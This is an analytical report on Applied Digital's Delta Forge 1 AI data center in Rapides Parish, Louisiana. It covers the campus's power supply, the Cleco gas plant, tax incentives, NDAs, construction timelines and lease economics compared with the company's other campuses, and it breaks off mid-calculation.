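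It is a huge load for a utility of Cleco's size. Muller (2026), in *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish*, compared 300 MW to the demand of about 200,000 homes at summer peak. That counts only the computers. At the same rate, 430 MW equals about 287,000 homes, and Cleco has only about 298,000 customers in total, according to The Advocate's *Public Notice (Rate Case)*. (Some of those customers are businesses that use far more than a home does.)

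Cleco says on its project page that it will meet the campus's demand from its existing plants and a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy power from someone else's plant. Baton Rouge Business Report says the agreement lasts ten years and lets Cleco secure extra capacity, including 370 MW from the Tenaska Frontier power station in Texas. That plant would cover 86% of the campus's maximum demand.

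Cleco's power purchases would last ten years, which is shorter than the 15-year lease. If they start in 2027, Cleco will need another source from about 2037, when Meta's subsidiary will still have five or six years left on its lease. The obvious replacement would be the 756 MW gas plant that Cleco wants to build.

Cleco says it needs that plant because older ones will retire, not because of the data center, and that it identified the need long before Applied Digital was involved. Its past plans partly support this. *Cleco's Energy Plan* (Smith, 2023), written for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reported that Cleco's long-range plan in 2023 already included a new gas plant. But that was a 400 MW plant, which Cleco wanted in order to make up for the 200 MW that its Madison Unit 3 coal plant would lose by running carbon-capture equipment.

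Cleco now proposes a plant nearly twice as big, and the reason for it has changed. The extra 356 MW is close to what the data center needs, but that could be a coincidence. Entergy's three plants for Meta are 754 MW each, which suggests that about 750 MW is a common size for a new gas plant. Cleco probably needed a gas plant anyway, but it is less clear that it needed one this large or this soon.

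### Who pays for it

Baton Rouge Business Report says Applied Digital will pay the full cost of connecting the campus, including new substations, upgrades to existing ones and transmission work. It will also fund the ten-year purchase agreement. But the gas plant would serve all of Cleco's customers, so they would all pay towards it, including Applied Digital, through its electricity charges.

In May, Cleco's chief executive, Bill Fontenot, said the data center would reimburse the costs of infrastructure and power generation. A customer could easily take that to include the new plant, but Cleco assumes in its projections that other customers will pay for part of it.

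Cleco estimates that Applied Digital will pay nearly $3 billion over 15 years in charges other than fuel. That is about $200 million a year, or 40% of the average rent at Delta Forge 1. If the campus draws 80% of its maximum demand on average, the charges come to about 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel. If Applied Digital passes them on, as it does with CoreWeave, Meta's subsidiary will pay an average of about $700 million a year for rent and power, plus fuel. When the lease comes up for renewal, Meta will compare that total with the cost of space elsewhere, so a rise in Cleco's charges could weaken Applied Digital's bargaining position even though the tenant would pay the increase.

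Cleco projects a net benefit to existing customers of more than $700 million over the same 15 years. Divided equally among 298,000 customers, that is about $13 a month. A typical household would probably get less, since large businesses pay a bigger share of the bills.

The projection depends heavily on what Cleco would have built without the data center. Cleco counts Applied Digital's contribution to the cost of the new plant as a saving, which is fair if Cleco would have built the same plant at the same time anyway. If it would have built a smaller plant or waited, part of the $700 million is not a saving.

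Cleco expects the plant to run for about 30 years. If construction takes as long as Entergy's, the plant won't open much before 2030, so more than half of its life will remain if Meta's subsidiary leaves in 2042 or 2043. Unless Cleco's contract with Applied Digital outlasts the lease, Cleco would then have to find another large customer for the power or recover more of the cost from its other customers. Those customers therefore share some of the renewal risk that Applied Digital's shareholders and lenders face.

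### What the state regulator has to approve

The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates Cleco. Cleco says the commission reviews and approves all such agreements and requests for new generation. Smith notes that a new gas plant needs advance approval.

In December 2025 the commission voted 4-1 to fast-track new generation for major industrial customers, The Center Square reported. The commission aims to decide within eight months, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026). The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, objected in *New Data Center Pathway Approved At Residents’ Expense* (2025) that the change waives requirements that protect existing customers. It is unclear whether Cleco is using the fast track. If Cleco applied after the May announcement and the review takes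 the full eight months, the decision will come in early 2027 or later.

It is also unclear whether the commission has approved the supply agreement with Applied Digital. Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Agenda Business and Executive Session* (2026), for the meeting of 16 September, lists no vote on the agreement or on Cleco's gas plant. It does list a possible vote to hire the law firm Fishman Haygood for the "certification of new large load". The agenda names neither the customer nor the utility, so the load could be Delta Forge 1 or something else.

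In November the commission unanimously approved the sale of Cleco to two investment firms, Bernhard and Stonepeak, according to WBRZ's *Gov. Landry, economic development secretary applaud unanimous approval of Cleco acquisition* (2026). That vote did not approve the gas plant or the power deal.

The commission looks unlikely to refuse outright. In August 2025 it approved Entergy's three plants for Meta over the objections of environmental, consumer and industrial groups, and four months later it sped up the process. Even if it turned down Cleco's gas plant, the first computers at Boyce could still run on existing plants and the Texas purchase. A delay to the supply agreement or the transmission work would be a more serious problem for Applied Digital.

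Cleco has separately applied to change its rates from 1 July 2027, almost exactly when the campus is due to open, so customers may find it hard to tell how much of any change in their bills comes from the data center.

### Closed-loop cooling

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, which works well but uses up the water. Delta Forge 1 will instead circulate coolant through a closed loop of pipes. Pumps will move the coolant past the chips, where it absorbs heat, then to outdoor equipment that releases the heat into the air, and back to the chips. After the first fill, the loop needs only small top-ups.

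This saves a lot of water. Evaporating one litre removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 300 MW by evaporation alone would take about 125 litres a second, or nearly 3 million gallons a day at full load.

Ralph Hennessy, executive director of England Airpark, the local development authority, told Rapides Parish Journal that the campus would have a modest effect on water demand. His claim is physically sound if Applied Digital builds what it has described. The company calls its cooling "waterless", which overstates the case, since staff and maintenance need water even if cooling the chips consumes none. Residents would learn more from a daily limit in gallons than from "modest" or "waterless".

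The drawback is higher electricity use. Outdoor air can cool the liquid only to slightly above the air temperature, so on a 35°C (95°F) afternoon Applied Digital may have to run chillers, which work like very large air conditioners. Evaporation can cool the liquid below the air temperature, though less effectively in a climate as humid as Louisiana's. Cooling on such days helps explain why the campus may draw up to 130 MW more than its computers use.

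Applied Digital's experience in North Dakota is only a rough guide to Boyce, because cold air does much of the cooling in North Dakota for several months of the year. The extra electricity for cooling at Boyce should cost Applied Digital little if Meta's subsidiary reimburses it. Some of the water use also moves to power plants, since many gas plants evaporate water to cool their steam.

### Will the first building open by mid-2027?

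In a November investor presentation, Applied Digital repeated its estimate of 14 to 18 months for a standard 150 MW building, according to Basis Desk's *Applied Digital Files SEC Update on 150 MW AI Factories* (2026). The estimate has therefore not lengthened again since the annual report.

The range puts completion between March and July 2027 if counted from the start of site work in January 2026, or between late June and late October 2027 if counted from late April 2026, when Meta's subsidiary signed. The company hasn't said which starting point it uses. But crews were still at the earliest visible stages of site work in March 2026, so the later window looks more realistic for a complete building.

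"Mid-2027" may still hold, because Applied Digital promised only first operations by then. At Polaris Forge 1, it promised the second building for mid-2026 and delivered half of it that June. The other half followed about three months later, going by *Applied Digital Falls 4% Despite Bringing 75 MW Online* (Moadel, 5 October 2026). The 75 MW in that headline must be additional to June's, because CoreWeave had 250 MW running there by 1 October, the full capacity of the first two buildings. The same pattern at Boyce would mean 75 MW around the end of June 2027 and the rest of the first building by about October.

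Applied Digital opened the first building at Polaris Forge 1 when it said it would, but it gave that date only about three months ahead, when most of the work was done. The second building is a fairer test because the company set the date about a year ahead, closer to the roughly 14 months' notice it gave at Boyce. It met that date for half the building.

Applied Digital's record may also make it look more capable than it is, because it was already running a mining site at Ellendale when it built Polaris Forge 1. It knew the utility and had a large power supply nearby. At Boyce, the site and the utility are both new to the company. The first AI building in North Dakota also took longer than 14 months. Work was under way by the end of May 2024, at least 16 months before the building opened.

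The first 75 MW of computers would need only about 108 MW of utility power, a quarter of the maximum, so Cleco may not have to finish every upgrade before the computers can start running. The second building's schedule also has some slack. Applied Digital plans to complete deliveries in the first half of 2028, so even an 18-month build could start as late as December 2026.

Delta Forge 1 was one of four data centers under construction in Louisiana on 13 October, according to *Four data centers are rising at once in Louisiana* (Barnes, 2026). The other three belong to Meta, Amazon and Hut 8. The four represent more than $81.6 billion of investment, of which Delta Forge 1 accounts for about 4%. Its builders have to compete for electricians and pipefitters with much larger projects, including one that belongs to Applied Digital's own tenant.

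"Under construction" can mean anything from foundations to final testing, so Barnes's report is weak evidence about the date. News that the substation was carrying power would be much better. For now, the campus looks likely to have some working capacity by autumn 2027 but unlikely to have a complete first building by the end of June.

### What a delay could cost

Applied Digital has not published the penalties for late delivery at Boyce. Landlords often agree to give the tenant a day or more of free rent for each day they are late. At the estimated first-year rent, 75 MW would bring in about $105 million a year. If that capacity arrived three months late, Applied Digital would wait three months for about $26 million of rent. If the lease also gave two free days for each late day, the company would lose another $53 million after delivery.

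The cost of a delay to Applied Digital would depend largely on its cause. Leases usually excuse a landlord for some events outside its control, such as a hurricane, but the parties have to negotiate who bears the risk of a late grid connection. If Meta's subsidiary took on that risk, a delay by Cleco would postpone the rent without adding a penalty. If Applied Digital took it on, the company could owe damages because of a power line it doesn't control. If a builder causes the delay, Applied Digital may be able to recover some of the money, since construction contracts often require the builder to pay a fixed sum for each late day.

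A delay could also leave Applied Digital paying for electricity it can't use, if its obligation to fund the Texas capacity starts on a fixed date whether or not the campus is open. Meta's subsidiary would have little reason to reimburse those charges before it had a building.

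## What the parish and the state were told, gave and expect

Applied Digital negotiated the tax terms for Delta Forge 1 with Louisiana officials who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Some members of Louisiana Economic Development, the state agency that recruits businesses, signed in December 2024, a year before the company bought the land, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. At least five state senators and the parish assessor, who values property for tax, also signed. The agreements called the campus "Project Lightning" or "Project Pixel".

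The local negotiator was the England Economic and Industrial Development District, a public body that covers all of Rapides Parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county). The state created the district to replace the economic benefits lost when England Air Force Base closed. Every member of its board signed an NDA.

### From code names to a town hall

On 22 January 2026 the board discussed Project Lightning in a closed session of less than 40 minutes, according to the minutes in the England Economic and Industrial Development District's *Board of Commissioners Special Board Meeting* (2026). Louisiana law lets public bodies keep such negotiations private, so the board could have met in closed session even without NDAs.

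Butler (2026), in *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm*, identified Applied Digital the same day from independent sources. The main text of the district's *Resolution No. 001-2026* (2026), which the board introduced that day, refers to the developer only as "a Company" and has blanks where the estimates of local economic benefit should be. Applied Digital's name does appear in the exhibits, in a note that it would provide a missing land description. The resolution also describes the company as still choosing between Rapides Parish and other states, although Applied Digital had bought the site in December.

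The resolution proposed a special subdistrict covering the 672 acres, with power to borrow and levy sales taxes. Creating it was also a step toward a property tax deal. The board held a public hearing on 26 February and approved the subdistrict that month. Residents at the February meeting asked about water and electricity bills.

Officials kept playing the project down. The district's *Economic Development Committee* (2026) minutes of 23 March record that there was "no real project as of now" and that the drilling and site preparation were at Applied Digital's own risk. This was accurate only in the narrow sense that the company had neither a tenant nor a tax deal. The earthworks were visible from the road, and a local restaurant had already agreed to cater for the construction workers.

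The board met privately again for almost two hours on 20 April, the day an Applied Digital subsidiary signed the first Delta Forge 1 lease. On 23 April the board approved the tax terms in public, and Applied Digital announced the lease. The district's *Board of Commissioners Regular Board Meeting* (2026) lists eight commissioners in favour and none against, although it gives the total as seven. Butler's *Data center pursuit moves to next step* (2026), published the day after the vote, reported that the ninth commissioner present abstained because his law firm had worked for Applied Digital. The story still described the deal as depending on whether the company found a tenant.

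Governor Jeff Landry and other officials formally announced the campus on 26 May. Two days later, *Local, Regional and State Partners Collaborate to Secure $3.6 Billion AI Factory* (2026), a release from the regional development organisation Louisiana Central, reported that Applied Digital had entered into the property tax agreement. This was overstated, because the board had approved only a term sheet, an outline that binds neither side to sign. Under the district's *Resolution* (2026) of 23 April, the tax terms take effect only when the board approves a final contract, and the district's minutes of 28 May describe that contract as still "being drafted". It is unclear whether the board has approved it since.

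In June, officials and company representatives told residents at a town hall in Boyce that a third-party environmental study had found negligible impact. They then acknowledged that they would not release the study, and the crowd booed.

### The sales tax exemption

The state's main contribution is an exemption from sales tax and from use tax, the equivalent charge on goods that a buyer brings in from another state. The exemption began with Meta, now the tenant's parent company. When Meta was considering its own campus in Richland Parish, it told officials the project could not go ahead unless it could avoid sales tax on its servers and equipment, according to *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025).

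Lawmakers couldn't take up tax bills in their regular 2024 session. Instead, in Act 730, they extended an existing rebate for rural broadband cable to cover data centers (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 730 (HB 827)*, 2024). A special session later that year turned the rebate into an exemption.

The current law, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 47:305.73*, covers nearly everything a data center buys:

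- servers, software and networking equipment, including replacements and upgrades
- substations, generators, batteries and cooling systems
- building materials, engineering and design

The exemption covers state and local sales taxes for 20 years, and the state can renew it for another ten. To qualify, an operator must swear that the project will create at least 50 permanent jobs and that the operator intends to invest at least $200 million by July 2029. These minimums are far below what has been promised for Delta Forge 1, which is four times the jobs and 18 times the investment. If the operator breaks its obligations, the state can end the agreement and collect the unpaid tax.

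Louisiana's revenue department says it can't estimate what the exemption will cost, Mckendry reported for The Center Square. The article also cites a projected loss of $1.71 billion in fiscal 2027. That figure must cover more than data centers, because the article puts it at about $1.33 billion in fiscal 2023, before the data center incentive existed.

Officials put total investment in Delta Forge 1 at $7.2 billion, including the tenant's spending, The Center Square reported in *Central Louisiana lands $3.6B data center*. Subtracting the $3.6 billion data center leaves $3.6 billion for the tenant, which looks low. At the $37 million per MW that CoreWeave borrowed against its GPUs in December, computers for 300 MW would cost about $11 billion. Louisiana's 5% state sales tax on the tenant's purchases would come to roughly $180 million on the lower figure and $550 million on the higher one.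 Local sales tax and each later generation of computers would add to both amounts.

Meta's subsidiary gets this benefit only if the state's agreement lists it as an eligible recipient, which seems very likely. The exemption may therefore be worth more to the tenant than to Applied Digital, and it probably helped Applied Digital attract the tenant. Not all of the exempted tax counts as lost revenue, because Alabama, Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas offer similar breaks, and without the exemption Louisiana might have had no purchases to tax.

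### The payment in lieu of property tax

The parish's contribution is a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) agreement, under which a company pays agreed sums instead of ordinary property tax. The agreement runs for 15 years from the first certificate of occupancy, with two five-year renewals, according to the board papers for 23 April, the district's *Meeting Notice* (2026).

| Years | Payment per year | Total |
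|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $26.4 million to $27.4 million | $133 million |
| 6 to 10 | $23.4 million to $25.4 million | $125 million |
| 11 to 15 | $22.4 million to $23.4 million | $115 million |
| 16 to 20, if renewed | $20.4 million to $22.4 million | $106 million |
| 21 to 25, if renewed | $19.4 million to $20.4 million | $98 million |

The company would also pay $18 million a year for three years into a fund for regional projects and local public bodies. Butler noted in *Data center, UCore, executive pay on England agenda* (2026) that the term sheet doesn't say who would hold that money.

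Louisiana Central advertised about $575.5 million in local tax revenue "over the life of the project". That nearly matches the schedule's $577 million total, which assumes both renewals. The first 15 years bring $373 million. The rest, as with the lease, depends on options that nobody has exercised. But if the PILOT ended after 15 years, ordinary property tax would apply to whatever was left on the site.

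The schools would get the largest published share, $206 million over 27 years. The Center Square also reported $88 million for the sheriff and $77 million for the parish government.

The term sheet contains no estimate of the tax the parish would forgo, but the land tax offers a way to make one. It rose from roughly $3,900 a year to about $300,000 when the assessor reclassified the site from farmland to industrial land, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 672-acre Rapides Parish project*. The new bill is about 1.2% of the land's value of $25.3 million. (The newspaper calls this the assessed value, but it is so close to the purchase price of $26.9 million that it is almost certainly the market value.)

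Louisiana taxes land on 10% of its value, and commercial buildings and equipment on 15%. At the same local rates, the yearly tax on the campus's buildings and equipment would be about 1.8% of their value. On $3.6 billion, that is about $64 million in the first full year, more than twice the scheduled $27.4 million. The gap would narrow as the equipment aged. But the PILOT also covers the tenant and its movable property, which appears to include the computers. If those cost $11 billion, ordinary tax on them could add nearly $200 million in the first year, though this would fall quickly as the computers lost value.

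The parish would collect none of this if Applied Digital built elsewhere. That threat was weaker than usual because the company had bought the land and started work before the board agreed to anything. But it had spent only a small part of the $3.6 billion and could still have left. The parish could probably have asked for somewhat more, but it's hard to tell how much.

The payment matters less to Applied Digital than the rent or the interest rate. If the company couldn't pass it on to the tenant, the $27.4 million would take about 7% of what remains of the first year's rent after running costs. That share would shrink each year, because the payments fall over time and the rent probably rises.

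Under a later deal, an Applied Digital campus in Alabama would pay $270 million in "community benefits" over 20 years, according to the September article *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center* (Everett, 2026). The Rapides schedule comes to $479 million over its first 20 years, excluding the regional fund. The Rapides terms look better, unless the Alabama project also pays substantial taxes outside that total.

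### Jobs, and what $18 million per job means

The state agency Louisiana Economic Development expects 200 permanent jobs on site, 218 indirect jobs at other employers and more than 1,000 construction jobs at the peak. The Center Square reversed the first two figures, reporting 218 direct and 200 indirect jobs. It also reported 1,500 construction workers at the peak, which matches the company's January estimate.

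The wage figures differ more. The January resolution gives an average wage of $65,000 for the 200 permanent jobs. By the May announcement, the state was promising 150% of the state average wage, or roughly $90,000 according to *Applied Digital Announces Historic $3.6 Billion AI Campus in Rapides Parish* (2026). The Center Square reports a combined payroll of $32.67 million for 418 direct and indirect jobs, or about $78,000 each. That fits a direct wage of $90,000 if the indirect jobs pay about $67,000.

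The higher wage is the more reliable figure, because the term sheet ties the company's payments to it. Within five years of occupancy, the company must create 200 full-time jobs that pay at least 150% of the state average, before benefits. In January it expected to hire them within one year. If it falls 10% short, its yearly payment rises by 18%. On a payment of $26.4 million, each missing job would cost about $238,000 a year, well over twice the expected salary. If it misses more than half the jobs, it owes full property tax. If the final contract keeps these terms, Applied Digital and its tenant would have a strong reason to fill the jobs.

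The $3.6 billion investment comes to $18 million for each of the 200 permanent jobs. A data center employs very few people for its cost, so a parish that mainly wanted jobs would do better with almost any factory. Nearly all the money is private, so the public isn't paying $18 million per job. The figure also leaves out tax receipts, which are probably the larger local benefit. The first year's PILOT payment alone would exceed the payroll for all 200 jobs, even at $90,000 each.

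The investment per job also depends on whose spending is included, and it is $36 million with the tenant's share. Louisiana Economic Development's *Louisiana Leading the Next Generation of Data Centers* lists more than $81.6 billion of investment and 2,025 direct jobs statewide, or about $40 million per job, so Delta Forge 1's ratio isn't unusual.

### Was the secrecy necessary?

Residents objected to being informed late as much as to the campus itself. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy who livestreamed the June meeting, told NPR that information "should have been available before decisions were made, not after". McManus accepted that data centers have to go somewhere and welcomed the prospect of local jobs.

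Ralph Hennessy, the district's executive director, replied that Applied Digital had required the NDAs, that they are legal and that they are necessary for economic development. He called the critics a "vocal minority". Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana Economic Development, argued that companies won't share their plans without NDAs, and that the agreements allow officials to bring more people into the talks. In Rapides, officials did bring in senators, the assessor and a whole board, but none of those people could then ask their constituents what they thought.

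Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, was more sympathetic to the residents, and said of NDAs that "it just feels sneaky to people". He said the main reason for using them was securities law. Applied Digital is a listed company, so news of a possible new campus can move its share price. An official who bought shares after hearing about it privately might break insider trading rules without realising it, and an NDA provides a clear warning.

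This is a good reason to warn officials, but a weaker one for withholding information from the public. Securities law doesn't stop a company from announcing a project to everyone at once, which would remove the problem. The reason also weakened over time. Applied Digital was describing Delta Forge 1 to investors by 8 April and announced the lease on 23 April, yet the environmental study was still secret in June. If the study found negligible impact, it's hard to see how publishing it could have affected the share price.

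West Feliciana Parish, where the listed company Hut 8 is building a $10 billion data center, is a useful comparison. Its president, Kenny Havard, told NPR that the parish made the deal without NDAs. The parish has posted the signed contract on its website, along with land appraisals and agreements on water and power. Havard would accept secrecy for a company's proprietary information but not for land sales or tax incentives.

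West Feliciana shows that a parish can publish the terms of a listed company's deal, but not that it can negotiate one openly from the start. In late 2024 Havard said that NDAs prevented the release of specifics about a large data center in the parish, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Meta's reported arrival is expected to invite a new era of investment*. That was probably the same project. The NDAs may have bound other people, or Havard may have later changed his approach.

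The Rapides district had published the full PILOT term sheet by the day of the vote, and the Rapides Parish Journal reported its main terms that morning. Residents could read what the company would pay, but they had very little time to object before the board approved the terms.

The term sheet also contained more information about the tenant than the officials disclosed. In March the tenant's identity was still under NDA, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s data center boom reaches new heights* (2026). But the tax terms required a US technology company with yearly revenue above $100 billion, or an affiliate of one. Only a handful of companies met that requirement, including Meta. Applied Digital didn't name a Meta subsidiary as the tenant until December.

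Such agreements are common elsewhere. Researchers in Virginia found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 data center projects they surveyed. In Louisiana, records requests turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024, for projects of various kinds. *'A muzzle on elected officials'* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Louisiana officials also signed them for Amazon's $12 billion data centers. Critics argue that this secrecy helps developers play counties off against each other, because only the developer knows what each has offered.

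Legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills to ban NDAs for data centers, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has barred the agencies he oversees from using them on such projects. In Louisiana, Governor Landry ordered new standards for companies that want the sales tax exemption for their projects, including protection for electricity customers and benefits for the community, but the published list doesn't mention NDAs.

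Applied Digital may need the parish's cooperation again, because the term sheet requires a new PILOT agreement for anything beyond the first 300 MW and more than half of the site is still empty. Residents will know the company's name before those talks begin, which they did not the first time.

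## Polaris Forge 3 and the other leases compared

Four weeks after announcing the Delta Forge 1 lease, Applied Digital announced a nearly identical one at a fourth campus, Polaris Forge 3. The tenant, almost certainly a Meta subsidiary again, leased 300 MW for 15 years for about $7.5 billion on take-or-pay terms. Its renewal options would bring the total to about $18.2 billion over 30 years. Applied Digital expects the first computers to start in August 2027, soon after those at Boyce.

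The matching rent is some evidence that Applied Digital didn't undercharge at Boyce just to get a tenant. By May it already had the Delta Forge 1 lease, and it still accepted the same rent. But the two companies may have negotiated both deals together, so a lease with a different tenant would be a better test. The match also suggests that location hardly affects the rent, and that Meta is paying for a standard building wherever Applied Digital can get power.

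### Polaris Forge 3 is in Oliver County, North Dakota

In May, Applied Digital said only that Polaris Forge 3 covered more than 600 acres in a northern state. Fierce Network's *Applied Digital inks $7.5B lease for fourth AI factory campus* added only that the first two Polaris Forge campuses are in North Dakota. A month later, *Montana-Dakota Utilities Announces Electric Service Agreement with Applied Digital* (2026), from the local utility's parent company, MDU Resources, placed the site near Center, a small city northwest of Bismarck. *Oliver County*, a petition by residents who wanted to stop the project, places it between Center and Hannover.

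The county had already paused data centers twice while it tried to write rules for them, according to *North Dakota Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local bans. The first pause ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The second expired in August 2025, before the county had adopted any rules. In March 2026 Applied Digital held an information meeting in Center, and the next day the county commission voted for a third pause, this one lasting 180 days. Some residents wanted up to three years, according to Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026). Applied Digital responded that it would "monitor opportunities" in the area.

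Oliver County's moratorium was due to last until about 9 September, so it was still in force when Applied Digital announced the lease on 20 May, unless the county had lifted it early. This matters more in North Dakota than elsewhere. Local permits are the only approval a developer needs before building a data center there, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Data center dilemma* (2026), and the state requires no formal environmental review. Some counties had lifted their moratoria by May, but it is unclear whether Oliver County was one of them, or whether it has since given Applied Digital a permit. On 22 June MDU Resources was still calling the campus "proposed".

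The August 2027 date looks hard to meet if work had to wait for the moratorium to end. Applied Digital usually takes 14 to 18 months per building, so if it started in September, it would finish the first one between November 2027 and March 2028. It could still open half of that building in August, but only by working at its fastest pace. At Ellendale, it opened half a building a few months before the rest was ready.

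### Power that still needed approval

Applied Digital described Polaris Forge 3 in May as having about 430 MW of "grid-connected utility power". It signed the electricity agreement on 17 June, four weeks later, and the agreement still needed approval. Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), the utility's request to the state regulator, lists what has to happen before it must supply any power:

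- The North Dakota Public Service Commission approves the agreement, allows it to run for 15 years and certifies the new service.
- MISO, which runs the regional grid, approves its review of the added load.
- Montana-Dakota completes enough of the new lines and equipment to serve the site.
- Federal regulators give any approvals that the utility considers necessary.

The public version appears to black out two more conditions. If any condition remains unmet on 31 July 2028, either side can generally cancel on 30 days' notice. That date is almost a year after the planned opening, so the electricity agreement could stay in force through a long delay. Whether Meta's lease could too depends on deadlines that Applied Digital hasn't published. It is unclear whether the commission has approved the electricity agreement.

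The commission has almost no say over where data centers go, but it has some power here because it regulates Montana-Dakota. It doesn't set rates for the cooperative that supplies Harwood. In North Dakota's last legislative session, Applied Digital opposed a bill that would have required data center developers themselves to get a state certificate. Legislators turned the bill into a study.

At Center, North Dakota, Applied Digital will buy energy from the market or arrange its own supply, according to MDU Resources, while Cleco plans to serve Boyce from its own plants and a ten-year power purchase. If Applied Digital passes its energy costs on to Meta, Meta will pay the same rent at both campuses but bear more of the energy price risk at Center.

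Montana-Dakota can also cut the supply during grid emergencies, with no yearly limit on how often or for how long. Applied Digital may keep the computers running on its own generators, and if they work, the tenant should notice nothing. If they fail, Applied Digital pays any resulting grid penalties and may also owe the tenant rent credits. Harwood has a similar arrangement. Paul Matthys, who runs the cooperative there, told Minot Daily News that the data center would be "first off and last on" in a disruption.

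### The first gigawatt

Polaris Forge 3 raised Applied Digital's leased capacity from 900 MW to 1,200 MW of critical IT load, and the company put "Surpassing 1 GW" in its headline. That capacity was leased, but only about 100 MW of it, or 8%, was running at the time.

The company put the matching utility power at about 1,670 MW. Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 account for 430 MW each, and Harwood needs about 280 MW, according to Minot Daily News. That leaves roughly 530 MW for Polaris Forge 1. Harwood's figure is 1.4 MW of utility power per megawatt of computers, close to the 1.43 at the two Meta campuses.

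By October, CoreWeave had 250 MW running at Polaris Forge 1. Applied Digital has kept signing leases, which now cover 1,560 MW, so only 16% of the leased capacity is known to be running. The company still has to deliver the other 1,310 MW, and it expects every campus to have at least some capacity open by mid-2028. Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*, reports that only $468 million of the contracted revenue, about 1%, is due in the near term.

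### Delta Forge 2

On 8 June Applied Digital announced a 210 MW lease at Delta Forge 2, a campus in "a new southern state". The lease is worth about $5.2 billion over its 15-year base term, or $12.7 billion over 30 years with all renewals. The company expects to open the first part in the first quarter of 2028. It didn't name the state, but Alabama is the most likely one, because Applied Digital later announced a $3.2 billion data center in Tuscaloosa County.

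Delta Forge 2 may have room for another tenant. When Applied Digital added it to the portfolio, total utility power rose by 480 MW, from about 1,670 MW to 2,150 MW, but the lease covers only 210 MW of computers. At the ratio used for Polaris Forge 3, those computers need about 300 MW, and the remaining 180 MW could support roughly 125 MW more. The whole gap between utility power and computer power can be treated as cooling at Delta Forge 1, but probably not here. Alternatively, some of the increase may be power that Applied Digital added at an older campus.

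### The lease of 23 November

The newest lease covers 150 MW for 18 years and is worth about $5.4 billion, or $12.7 billion over 33 years with all renewals. Faisal reports that delivery should begin in the first half of 2028, subject to utility arrangements and regulatory approvals. *AI-fastighetsbolag skriver hyresavtal värt över 50 miljarder* (Stenlund, 2026) gives the same capacity, length and base value.

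Scott calls this Applied Digital's "biggest lease ever", which is true only if you count the two leases at Delta Forge 1 separately. Together they are worth more, but each would be worth about $3.75 billion if they cover equal capacity.

Faisal doesn't name the campus for this lease, so its listing under Polaris Forge 1 in the earlier table of customers' shares is provisional. The lease could also be at Delta Forge 2, where the spare power and opening date would both roughly fit.

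The lease almost certainly doesn't replace any of CoreWeave's capacity, even if it is at Polaris Forge 1. Applied Digital had about $36.2 billion of contracted revenue before the deal. Adding $5.4 billion gives $41.6 billion, which fits the "above $41 billion" that Faisal reports. If the new tenant had taken over 150 MW from CoreWeave, losing about $4 billion of CoreWeave's rent would have brought the total below $38 billion.

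### Rent per megawatt

Dividing each lease's base value by its megawatts and years makes the deals easier to compare. The last two columns are estimates made with the same method as the 2.4% escalator for Delta Forge 1. CoreWeave's 3% comes from the payments listed in Applied Digital's accounts.

| Lease | Tenant | MW | Base value | Years | Value per MW-year | Yearly increase | First-year rent per kW-month |
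|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, 2025 | CoreWeave | 400 | $11.0 billion | 15 | $1.83 million | 3.0% | $123 |
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | Oracle | 200 | $5.0 billion | 15 | $1.67 million | Unknown | $112 to $117 |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | Meta subsidiary | 300 | $7.5 billion | 15 | $1.67 million | 2.4% | $117 |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | Almost certainly Meta | 300 | $7.5 billion | 15 | $1.67 million | 2.4% | $117 |
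| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | Almost certainly Meta | 210 | $5.2 billion | 15 | $1.65 million | 2.5% | $115 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed | 150 | $5.4 billion | 18 | $2.00 million | 3.0% | $128 |

The range for Polaris Forge 2 assumes annual increases of 2.4% to 3%. The small gap in rent per MW-year between Delta Forge 2 and the other Meta leases may be due to rounding. It disappears if Applied Digital rounded the Delta Forge 2 total down from just under $5.25 billion.

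Cass County Electric Cooperative, which sells Polaris Forge 2 its electricity, supports Bloomberg's reporting that Oracle is the tenant there. The cooperative's *May Editorial* names Oracle as the company that signed the 15-year lease. Oracle's credit appears to be at least four steps below Meta's, yet the two pay the same average rent. Oracle signed six months earlier in a rising market, so Meta probably got the better price relative to market rents at signing.

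CoreWeave pays about 10% more per MW-year than Meta, partly because its rent rises faster. Its estimated first-year rent is only about 5% higher. But CoreWeave signed in 2025, when rents rose by about 13% on JLL's figures. Allowing for the increases after CoreWeave signed, Applied Digital probably charged it roughly 10% to 15% more than a tenant with Meta's credit would have paid at the time. The warrants Applied Digital gave CoreWeave offset only a little of this premium. At the 4 December share price, exercising all of them would have gained CoreWeave about $127 million, or 1% of its rent.

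The higher rent didn't make up for the higher interest on the first two CoreWeave buildings. Applied Digital borrowed about $9.4 million per MW for them at 9.25%, versus 6.75% for Harwood. The extra 2.5 percentage points cost about $235,000 per MW a year, but CoreWeave's average rent is only about $167,000 per MW higher than Oracle's. The higher rate partly reflected Applied Digital's short record, as well as CoreWeave's credit. The higher rent easily covers the extra interest on the third CoreWeave building, where the rate was only a quarter of a point above Harwood's.

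### Why the November rent looks so high

The November lease is worth $2.0 million per MW-year, 20% more than Polaris Forge 3. Part of the difference comes from the lease being three years longer. When rent rises every year, extra years at the end have the highest rent and raise the average.

The lease's published totals give its likely escalator. If rent grows at one rate, g, for all 33 years, then:

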